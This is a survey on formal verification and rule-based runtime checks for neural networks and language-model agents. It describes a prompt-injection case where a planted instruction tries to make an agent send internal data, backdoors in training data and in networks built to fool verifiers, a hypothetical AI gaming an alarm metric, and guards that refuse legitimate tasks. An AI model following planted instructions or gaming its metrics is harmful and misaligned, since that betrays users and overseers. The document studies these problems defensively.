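A verifier proves properties of lists of numbers, but the properties people care about usually concern programs and the world. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-steering car that has to stay on a straight road six metres wide despite a changing crosswind. The controller receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the middle of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity.

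The network f in the controller expects numbers between 0 and 1. An embedding function e therefore converts a reading of x metres into (x + 4)/8, and an unembedding function u converts the network's output back into a velocity. If s is the rest of the program, the whole system is s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where u ∘ f ∘ e means applying e, then f, then u. The proof that the system has a property Ψ consists of three lemmas:

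1. Ξ(f): the network has a property Ξ, stated in terms of its own numbers.
2. ∀g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e): any network with Ξ gives a controller with property Φ, stated in metres.
3. ∀h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)): any controller with Φ gives a safe system.

For the car, Ψ is "the car never leaves the road". Φ is a condition on the controller c for a current reading x and a previous reading y, both at most 3.25 metres from the middle:

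|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

Substituting x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4 turns this into Ξ, for a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625:

|f(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25

An expert on cars can check Φ, but few people would notice if the 4 were missing from Ξ. Verifiers are good at proving lemma 1 and proof assistants at proving lemma 3, but neither suits lemma 2. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u, and in a proof assistant the user would have to write out Ξ by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Vehicle closes it by deriving Ξ automatically from Φ and the embedding functions.

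Inputs that are not numbers also complicate verification. Suppose a network has an input for "suspended", with 0 for yes and 1 for no. The exact precondition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such input doubles the number of cases, so twenty of them give about a million. Engineers therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also includes meaningless values such as 0.97. A proof for the whole interval also covers 0 and 1. But if the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.5, which no real person could trigger, the engineers do not know whether the network is safe at 0 and 1.

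For text, the interval can miss cases as well as include meaningless ones. The sentence benchmark in VNN-COMP covers questions to a chatbot, such as whether it is a robot. Its designers, again including Komendantskaya, used software to rewrite each sentence in several ways and a language model to turn every version into a point defined by 30 numbers. The specification is that a small network gives the same label throughout the smallest box containing these points. The proof does not cover new paraphrases that fall outside the box, or the language model that produces the numbers. Even within the boxes, 647 of the 1,080 checks found a counterexample, although the designers had trained the networks to resist such changes.

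### The implementation gap

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so it cannot represent 16,777,217. Suppose a door network computes

(16,777,216 + s) − 16,777,216,

where s is 1 for a suspended person and 0 for anyone else. Over the real numbers the result is always s, and a verifier could prove that suspended people stay out. On the computer, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, the result is 0, and Ben gets in.

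Real networks seldom contain anything this crude, but an attacker could plant it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Zombori and others, who built networks with backdoors that real-number verifiers cannot detect. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers had already proved.

The result also depends on the order of operations. If the computer subtracts first and adds s afterwards, the result is 1, and Ben stays out. An ONNX file does not specify the order, and a GPU that adds many numbers in parallel may use a different order from a CPU. At VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers had not seen this before. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

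Engineers can narrow this gap in several ways, each with a drawback. They can use a verifier whose bounds allow for rounding, as PyRAT's developers claim theirs does. They can convert the network to integers, for which the order of addition makes no difference, but this requires other verification methods. Or they can apply a general software verifier to the actual code, but such verifiers work poorly on large networks. VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes it explicit whether the solver may ignore rounding. A query normally names the number type that the network uses, and a user who writes `real` instead allows rounding to be ignored. Roy and colleagues included this option because banning real-number solvers would have excluded many existing tools.

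### Proof certificates

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way. All 50 tasks in SoundnessBench have counterexamples that are hard to find, so the 12 proofs reported by the verifier NeuralSAT and the 18 reported by CORA were all wrong. Both tools received points for these answers under strict scoring and penalties under scoring with tolerance.

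On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV came first under strict scoring, with 190 of 200 properties proved, but last under tolerant scoring, which counted 19 of those results as wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. Whether a property counts as proved should not depend on the tolerance the organisers choose.

A proof certificate lets a small, simple program check the answer. For the three-unit network, the certificate would list the split at x = 0 and a short calculation for each case. In the case x ≥ 0, the verifier has the facts

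y = 1 − x + h, h ≤ x/2 and x ≥ 0,

where h is the output of ReLU(x − 1). Adding h ≤ x/2 and half of x ≥ 0 gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the assumption that y exceeds 1.5. The certificate only has to contain the multipliers, 1 and ½. The checker does the addition, confirms that the bound on h is valid, and confirms that the cases cover all inputs. It doesn't need to know how the verifier found the multipliers, so a bug in the search cannot lead it to accept a false proof.

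The verifier Marabou produces such certificates. Its own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check as well. Researchers wrote another checker that uses exact arithmetic in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs, but it was slower. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring certificates at VNN-COMP as a longer-term goal.

### Five features, no complete tool

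Cordeiro and colleagues listed five things that a verification tool should offer and found no tool that offered all five. The table shows five of the eight tools they compared. A "Yes" in the table can mean a partial solution.

| | Vehicle | CAISAR | Marabou | α,β-CROWN | CBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous semantics | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Handles the embedding gap | yes | – | – | – | – |
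| Handles the implementation gap | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Proof certificates | – | – | yes | – | generic only |
| Supports training | yes | – | – | – | – |

CBMC is a general verifier for C programs. The most successful verifier in the competition has none of the five features, which fits the complaint that the field has rewarded speed. In principle, Vehicle and Marabou together have all five, but someone would still have to show that no information is lost between them.

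VNN-LIB 2.0 gives every verifier that adopts it a rigorous query language, and several teams have promised to adopt it. But a standard certificate format is still only a proposal, and a semantics for queries does not help with training or the embedding gap.

### Proofs about whole programs

The self-steering car shows what a complete proof looks like. Daggitt and colleagues model time in steps. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and each sensor reading is wrong by at most 0.25. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three successive positions. Without steering or a change in the wind, the car would drift as far in the second step as in the first. Steering adds c(r₁, r₀), where r₀ and r₁ are the sensor readings, and the wind adds a change d:

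p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c(r₁, r₀) + d

Each position equals the reading minus the sensor error, so with errors e₀ and e₁ this becomes

p₂ = [c(r₁, r₀) + 2r₁ − r₀] − 2e₁ + e₀ + d

Property Φ keeps the bracket below 1.25 in absolute value. The other terms add at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1, so the car is less than 3 metres from the middle of the road and still on it. The next reading is then less than 3.25 metres, so Φ applies again at the next step. The Agda proof uses this argument in an induction that covers journeys of any length and every controller that satisfies Φ. A verifier then has to prove the matching property Ξ for the actual three-layer, two-input network.

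The example is small because proof assistants alone have only handled networks with a few hundred units. Specialised verifiers reach millions of parameters, so it makes sense to divide the work between the two. But this car does not need a network, since the formula c = r₀ − 2r₁ makes the bracket exactly zero and satisfies Φ without training. The proof demonstrates a method but gives little indication of how hard it would be to find a suitable Φ for a car in traffic.

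Other researchers study the loop between controller and world without a proof assistant. Sasaki (2026) reports on a competition for systems with neural controllers and contrasts its closed-loop tasks with VNN-COMP's open-loop tasks, which concern the network alone. Tools such as CORA compute a region that contains all states the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on up to a time limit. This method requires no Φ, but the regions are larger than necessary, and the excess can build up with every step.

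A further approach is to turn the surroundings into part of the network, so that an ordinary verifier can check everything at once. Three VNN-COMP benchmarks do this:

| System | What the network includes | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks with 2 to 6 state variables | dynamics, controller and a learned description of the safe states | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 |
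| Quadrotor drone | a learned approximation of the flight dynamics, controller and stability measure | 275 | 68 | 12 |
| Aircraft on a taxiway | a learned image generator and the controller | 203,000 | 59 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN settled every one of these 152 checks. In the control tasks, each proof establishes that the system never leaves the states marked as safe. The drone benchmark asks whether the controller returns the drone to a stable position, and the taxiway benchmark asks whether the controller stays close to a simpler, linear model of itself.

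The last two results depend on learned models of the controller's surroundings. If the approximation of the drone's dynamics is wrong, the proof does not apply to the real drone. The aircraft's controller works from camera images, and nobody can write a formula for all images of a taxiway. The benchmark therefore uses a network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. This leaves the verifier with only four inputs, which makes the problem manageable, but the proof covers only images that the network can generate. It does not cover snowy days, for example, if the network never learned to generate snow.

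## Enforcing declarative rules while an agent acts

A proof about a network has to cover every relevant input before the network is installed. An alternative is to check each of the network's actions against a stated rule just before the action takes effect. A shield does this by blocking or reweighting an agent's actions. An agent is any system that acts repeatedly, such as a robot or a language model that books flights. The shield deals only with the proposed action, so the size of the network does not matter. But the shield needs a way to tell which actions are dangerous, and an action that is harmless now can lead to trouble later.

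### Computing a shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Such an agent learns that an action is bad only by trying it, so the shield must already work during training.

In one example, the agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

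The engineer begins by writing these requirements in linear temporal logic, where G means "always" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

A third formula does the same for opening the valve. All of these are safety properties, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment. McIlraith (2024), in *Using Formal Languages*, gives household examples, such as a robot that must not vacuum while someone is asleep: G(asleep → ¬vacuum). She also gives the rule that a robot helping someone from a car to the sidewalk must finish the job. Without a deadline, this rule is not a safety property, because a robot that has stopped halfway might still continue. A shield of this kind therefore cannot enforce it.

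The engineer also supplies a coarse model of the environment, in which the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 while it is closed. The model can leave out energy use, which the agent will learn about by itself.

The software then treats the problem as a game against the environment, which may choose any change that the model allows. It starts with all states in which the level is within the limits and repeatedly deletes those from which the environment can force a violation. Suppose the level is 98 and the valve has to stay open for one more second. The level could reach 100, so this state goes. For the same reason, 96 with two seconds left goes, and then 94 with three seconds left. Opening the valve at 94 is therefore unsafe, while at 93 the level can reach only 99. Similarly, closing the valve below 4 could empty the tank. If W is the set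 of states that survive, the safe actions in a state g are

safe(g) = { a : every state that can follow a in g is in W }

While the system runs, the shield either gives the agent this list to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the agent tries to open the valve at 95, the valve stays closed. When the shield replaces its choices, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

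Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, the action could lead to a violation. In their experiments, a simulated car never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of training without one. Shielded agents also learned to run the tank well much sooner. In a submarine video game, the shield prevented violations but did not improve the score. Each shield for which they report a time took two seconds or less to compute.

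These tests do not show what happens when the model is wrong. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 could bring the level to 102. The game also counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, so the shield no longer restricts anything after one occurs. An engineer would need a separate fallback for that case.

### Reweighting actions by their risk

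The tank's shield requires a known water level, but a car that detects obstacles with a camera can only estimate the probability that one is there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) therefore writes the safety rules as a ProbLog program whose uncertain facts come from neural networks. In its example, an obstacle is ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

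If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, the shield changes it to

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) · π(a|s) / Σ_b P(safe|s,b) · π(b|s)

Suppose the agent can only accelerate or brake, and braking is safe with probability 0.98:

| Action | Agent's choice | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.224 | 0.53 |
| brake | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.196 | 0.47 |

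The products add up to 0.42, the probability of a safe action without the shield. The shield raises it to 0.53 × 0.28 + 0.47 × 0.98 ≈ 0.61, but the car still accelerates towards a probable obstacle more than half the time. The formula excludes an action completely only if its probability of being safe is zero.

Training has to reduce the risk that remains after shielding, so Yang and colleagues add the semantic loss −log P(safe|s), computed for the shielded choice. The loss is about 0.50 here and falls as the agent learns to brake. Because the program is differentiable, the agent learns about the risk of every available action, including those it does not take.

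They compared this method with an unshielded agent and with a shield that rounds each sensor reading to "obstacle" or "no obstacle" and rejects unsafe actions. The figures are averages over two simple games and a car race:

| Compared with | Sensors | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | perfect | −50.2% | +0.5% |
| No shield | noisy | −51.3% | +4.5% |
| Rejecting shield | perfect | −25.7% | +4.8% |
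| Rejecting shield | noisy | −24.5% | +6.5% |

Enforcing safety did not reduce reward in these tests, but about half of the violations remained. In the car race, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors did not measure the car's momentum, so an action could pass the check when it was already too late to stay on the track.

A shield that looks further ahead can catch such cases, but it requires more computation. In the Pacman game, looking three steps ahead instead of one lowered the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 and increased the size of the arithmetic circuit from 116 to 8,246 nodes. With four steps, the circuit had 373,676 nodes, and evaluating it took 27 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second.

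*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the larger circuits by shielding whole behaviours, such as "drive to the next intersection". The safety of a behaviour is the expected product of the safety of its steps. A route of ten steps, each safe with probability 0.95, has a safety of 0.60. A twelve-step detour with a probability of 0.99 per step has a safety of 0.89, so it is safer despite being longer. The system learns these values from experience, without a model of the environment.

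On a map where the vehicle sometimes repeated its last move regardless of the action chosen, this method had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield, or 98% fewer if the system learned the safety values beforehand. The 98% figure presumably excludes violations during that earlier phase. On a larger map, the one-step shield had few violations, but its agent never reached the goal. Both tests assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. The learned values are only estimates, so the method lacks the guarantee that the tank's shield provides when its model is correct.

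### Policies for agents that call tools

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "cancel reservation 17" or "send this email". The model may misunderstand its task or follow an instruction someone has planted in a document, so it makes sense to put some checks outside the model.

Companies already use policy languages to control what people and programs may do, and the same languages can control an agent. In Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, part of the door policy looks like this:

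```
permit (principal in Team::"employees",
        action == Action::"enter", resource == Door::"main");
forbid (principal, action == Action::"enter", resource)
when { principal.suspended };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what the request concerns. For an agent, the action could be a tool and the resource a customer's booking. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). The order of the rules therefore makes no difference, and nobody can lift Ben's suspension by adding another `permit`.

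Missing data can still let Ben in. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the system ignores a rule that produces an error. If Ben's record had no entry for `suspended`, the `forbid` rule would produce an error and the `permit` rule would admit him. Cedar's validator compares the rules with a declared data format. If the format makes the entry optional, the validator rejects the rule until its author adds a test for whether the entry exists.

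Cedar also has no recursion, so it cannot express the door program's visitor rule for arbitrarily long chains of hosts. Datalog and languages that share its recursion can. Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, is based on Datalog. In tests by Cedar's own developers, Cedar reached decisions 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego.

### Checking a policy before use

Cedar's restrictions make its policies easy to analyse. A compiler translates a policy into a formula, and a solver looks for a request that makes the formula true. To check that the policy never admits a suspended person, one asks for a request r with

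allowed(r) ∧ suspended(r)

No such request exists under the two rules above, no matter who is in the records. If the employee rule alone excluded suspended people, as it does in the door program, the solver would return a suspended visitor as a counterexample.

To compare two versions of a policy, the solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a rewritten rule in a to-do-list application was meant to stop interns from creating lists, but the solver found that it also stopped them from viewing the lists they already owned. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on average. The translation is sound and complete, so the solver misses no counterexamples and reports no false ones. Amazon released the analysis tools as open source in June 2025, according to the references in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*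 (2026).

The designers also proved properties of the language in Lean. They test the Rust program that makes the decisions against the Lean version on random inputs, but have not proved that the two agree. Policies that a language model has translated from text need these checks most. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), for example, rejects generated Cedar rules that contradict one another.

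### Rules about what happened before

Whether an agent may send an email often depends on what it has read. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog for such rules. Their system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result as an event, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. In the notation of the door program, one of their policies is:

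```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
secret(E)  :- sensitive_input(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).
deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

Suppose an agent has to summarise a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document (event 3), reads an internal file (event 5) and tries to send an email (event 6). Event 6 depends on both reads, so it is tainted and secret, and FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow an email based only on the supplier's document. The rules do not rely on recognising the hidden instruction, so its wording makes no difference.

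*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) tracks data in a similar way for agents that run commands on a computer. It labels files, for example as "public" or "sensitive", and a copy of a sensitive file is also labeled sensitive. Tether can therefore allow an upload command and later refuse the same command because someone has copied sensitive data into the file. Policies are written in Lean, so policy writers can prove, for example, that no permitted sequence of commands includes network access after the agent has read a sensitive file.

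### Violations prevented and useful work refused

AgentDojo tests whether text planted in documents and messages can divert an agent from its task. Palumbo and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In every row of the table, the system also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

| Additional check | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
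|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A language model selects the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules about each action and its origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE's more permissive policy stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. The 0.9% attack rate includes attempts that FORGE blocked; without them, it is 0.2%. Compared with simple tool selection, the policy stopped a further 2.2 percentage points of attacks, but the agent's task completion fell by a further 10.9 points. That may be worthwhile for an agent with access to bank accounts, but hardly for one that sorts photos.

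Checks can also help an agent finish its work. On a customer-service test with three newer models, FORGE raised the share of completed airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% and of retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%, though one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on the airline tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a plausible reason for such gains. A forbidden change to a booking can make the task impossible to complete, and a check prevents the change so that the agent can try something else. This works when following the rules is part of the task, but on AgentDojo the rules often got in the way of the task.

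*NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. In one comparison, violations fell from 188 to 40 across 456 simulated conversations, while the agent changed records about as often as before. Judged by a separate reference set of rules, all 228 refusals in the airline tests and 153 of 159 in the retail tests were correct under the policy. This does not show that the policy itself was sensible.

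Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, and it wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but raise an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. These figures come from different tests and cannot be used to rank the systems, but they show how much false alarm rates can vary.

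Small tests are less informative. *ToolGuardian* (2026) used answer set programming to judge 20 scenarios and got all 20 right, but so did a simple hand-coded method and a language model given the full policy. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they acknowledge that the result shows only that the rules match the scenarios.

### Missing facts and harmful sequences

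FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are accurate. Because of Datalog's closed-world assumption, a confidential file that nobody has labelled counts as harmless. Tether records more dependencies than may actually exist, which is safer but leads to more refusals. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if none did. Tether cannot observe some activity, such as work inside a database. It can block all contact with such systems, but then the agent cannot use them for legitimate work either.

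Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together. Suppose a hospital's agent may order either of two drugs that are dangerous in combination. A rule that checks each order separately would allow both. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attacks made up of individually harmless tool calls had success rates above 90%.

A rule that checks the patient's earlier orders would refuse the second drug, provided that someone has listed the interaction. The tank's shield didn't need such a list because the software calculated that opening the valve at 94 could lead to an overflow, using a model that described everything the water might do. Nobody has a comparable model of what can follow from an email, a web search and a change to a customer database, so people still have to identify the dangerous combinations for agents that take such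 actions.

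## How much assurance a declarative specification can give

The shield for the water tank has three parts: a model of how the water level can change, a rule that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and a calculation of which valve settings obey the rule under that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that advanced AI systems should come with the same three parts, which it calls a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a system that could do great harm.

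### World model, specification and verifier

The world model describes mathematically what the AI system's actions can lead to. Without one, a verifier can only prove statements about the system's inputs and outputs, such as "if the level is 94 or more, the valve stays closed". Proving that the tank never overflows also requires a description of how the water can behave. The model has to include every effect that bears on the specification and may leave out the rest.

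The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification under the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Other people can check the result in both cases.

Declarative languages can be used for all three. The tank's rule is a formula in temporal logic. A world model can be a probabilistic program like the one about the burglar alarm or, if the probabilities are unknown, a list of everything that might happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such lists for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whatever people do. Such a model can be too conservative to be useful. For example, if every oncoming driver might swerve at any moment, the verifier can't prove that two cars can pass safely on a narrow road.

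The paper grades each ingredient by how much safety it would provide. For world models, level 1 is a simulator learned by a network that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to agree with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Cedar's check that a policy never admits a suspended person comes close to this, since it covers every possible request. For verifiers, the first five of ten levels are kinds of testing, and a finite amount of work gives a known limit on the risk only from level 8 upward.

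For specifications, level 7 is a complete formal statement of everything humans might want, which nobody knows how to write. Level 4 is more realistic. It is a logical formula in which networks define some of the terms, such as "pedestrian". A guarantee based on it depends on the networks having learned the intended meanings, and reasoning shortcuts show that they may not have. A high level for one ingredient doesn't make up for a low level for another, so even a perfect proof guarantees very little if the simulator is bad.

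### A proved program and a misread prescription

Suppose a hospital checks its prescriptions with a list of dangerous drug pairs and one rule:

```
alarm(P) :- prescribed(P, X), prescribed(P, Y), interacts(X, Y).
```

An engineer proves that the program raises an alarm for every prescription that contains a listed pair. A neural network reads the drug names from scanned forms and gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that it misreads at least one of five names is

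1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049,

so about 490 of every 10,000 five-drug prescriptions enter the program with a false fact. The proof holds for all 490, because it is about what follows from the `prescribed` facts. Whether the doctor wrote those names is a different question.

Most of these errors will do no harm. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 prescriptions contain exactly one dangerous pair. The program can miss a pair only when the network misreads one of its two drugs, which happens about 2% of the time, so the program misses about four pairs at most.

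The 4.9% figure depends little on whether the errors are independent. If errors always came five at a time on the same badly written form, 1% of prescriptions would contain a false fact, and if no form had more than one error, 5% would. Independence matters much more once the hospital adds a second network and sends every disagreement to a pharmacist. If the two networks err independently, both misread the same name 0.01% of the time, so at most 0.05% of prescriptions get through with a false fact, and the pharmacist sees about one prescription in ten. But if both networks misread the same smudged names in the same way, the second catches none of the errors and the rate stays at 4.9%.

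Correct reading is only one of the conditions on which the proof depends:

| Condition | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts match the form | the network misreads a name | compare a sample with pharmacists' readings |
| The facts are complete | the patient also takes something bought in a shop | ask patients |
| The list of pairs is complete | researchers have only just discovered an interaction | compare the list with new studies |
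| The rule expresses what doctors mean | three drugs are dangerous only in combination | have doctors review the rule and try cases |
| The hospital runs the proved program | someone has installed a newer version | compare the installed file with the proved one |
| The compiler, computer and proof checker work | one of them has a bug | use a second, independent checker |
| Alarms have an effect | busy staff dismiss them | review dismissed alarms |

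If the program can miss a dangerous pair only when at least one condition fails, then

P(missed pair) ≤ P(condition 1 fails) + … + P(condition k fails),

whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose misread names contribute 5% to this sum, incomplete facts 3% and all the other conditions together 1%. Replacing a program that works 99.9% of the time with a proved one removes a further 0.1 percentage points. A better scanner could remove several. The proof is therefore most valuable where the other terms are already small, as they are when the prescriptions arrive electronically and nothing has to read them from paper.

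### When an attacker chooses the errors

A 1% error rate describes accidental mistakes, but someone who supplies part of a network's training data may also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain mark. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a logic program limits the damage. They compared DeepProbLog with ordinary networks on four tasks, using the same image-reading network in both. In the arithmetic tasks, the system reads one digit from an image and receives the other directly, which the attacker cannot alter. The table shows how often BadNet, one of the four attacks they tried, succeeded.

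| Task | Answer the attacker wants | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Addition | any wrong answer | 98.4% | 92.6% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Matching clothes | bag | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Driving | go forward and stop at once | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Driving | go forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |

The attacker can change how the network reads the image but can't change the rules. When the task is multiplication, no misreading can produce 13, because no two digits have that product. An answer of 0 only requires the network to read the marked image as a 0, whatever the other digit is. When the task is addition, any one misreading gives 13 for at most one of the ten possible values of the other digit, which is why the attack succeeds about 10% of the time.

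The driving task matters most for safety. Its rules exclude going forward and stopping at once, a contradictory command that would be easy to notice, but they allow going forward, which an attacker who wanted a crash would choose. Corallo and colleagues also found that the network inside DeepProbLog learns to single out marked images just as the ordinary one does, so the rules only limit what the backdoor can achieve. The researchers describe DeepProbLog as more robust on average, but that average depends on which wrong answers they chose as targets, and a real attacker would pick one that the rules permit.

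### Can anyone specify harm?

One objection that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss to their own proposal is that the things people most want from an AI system are hard to state formally. Requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice would take a definition of harm and a very detailed world model, since the effect of advice depends on the life of the person who follows it. Requiring only that it never give advice it believes to be harmful would take a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed.

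Engineers can use a measurable proxy for harm, but a capable system may then improve the proxy without reducing the harm, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If the hospital let an AI system choose the drugs and judged it by the number of alarms, the system could lower that number by choosing new drugs not yet on the list of dangerous pairs.

One reply is to specify the whole system instead of the part that is hard to define. The paper takes this idea from earlier work on "verified AI" by its co-author Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley, and others. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but an engineer can require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object, and then work out which mistakes by the camera's neural network would make the car break that rule. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist might not matter, but missing both would. The specification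 becomes precise, but the proof now needs a model of how objects on the road appear in camera images. As with the aircraft on the taxiway, that model may also be a network.

Another suggestion is to let AI systems help, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. This method can expose a missing condition in the door policy, and it works well when people can judge the cases they are shown.

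Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. This is only partly convincing. A training objective can be somewhat wrong and still produce a useful model, and developers normally test the result. People are likely to test less when they have been promised a guarantee, so a wrong specification can do more damage.

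### Can a model of the world be good enough?

A second objection is that the world is too complex to model. The paper's best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The system can then check them while it runs. In the paper's design for a self-driving car, a monitor checks whether the assumptions about weather, roads and traffic still hold, and a simpler backup system takes over if they don't.

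The guarantee can also take the model's own unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a controller takes one step per second and ε is one in a million. The formula then guarantees safety with probability 0.996 for an hour, 0.92 for a day and 0.075 for 30 days. The true probabilities may be much higher, since a wrong prediction need not cause an accident. But for the guarantee to cover years of operation, the model must make far fewer than one error per million steps, or engineers must show that most of its errors are harmless.

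Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker because such a model might exist only inside a network that nobody can interpret. A verifier also has to cover everything the system might do, whereas an attacker needs to predict the outcome of only one plan.

### Proofs about outputs instead of networks

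The third objection is that verifiers can't handle networks anywhere near the size of commercial language models. But in many cases nobody has to verify the network. If a language model translates a program from C to Rust, a verifier can check that the two programs do the same thing, and the proof is equally good whether the translator was a person or a model that its developers don't understand. As with proof certificates for networks, people have to trust only the checker, not the search for the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues put the checker at a few hundred lines of code, which people can read in full.

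The method needs a specification for the output, and someone must be able to inspect the output before using it. A program, a chip design or a delivery schedule can meet both conditions, but a conversation usually meets neither because its effect depends on the listener.

### What ARIA has funded

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. It began in mid-2024 and will run until the end of 2027. Its plan has changed twice, both times because AI advanced faster than the programme's designers had expected.

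ARIA originally planned to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI applications with mathematical safety guarantees. It intended to give a single organisation £18 million for the machine learning this required, but cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no one, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to the programme's software tools instead.

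ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks and moved its focus to cybersecurity. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a related reason in the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be released only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI that has no gatekeeper.

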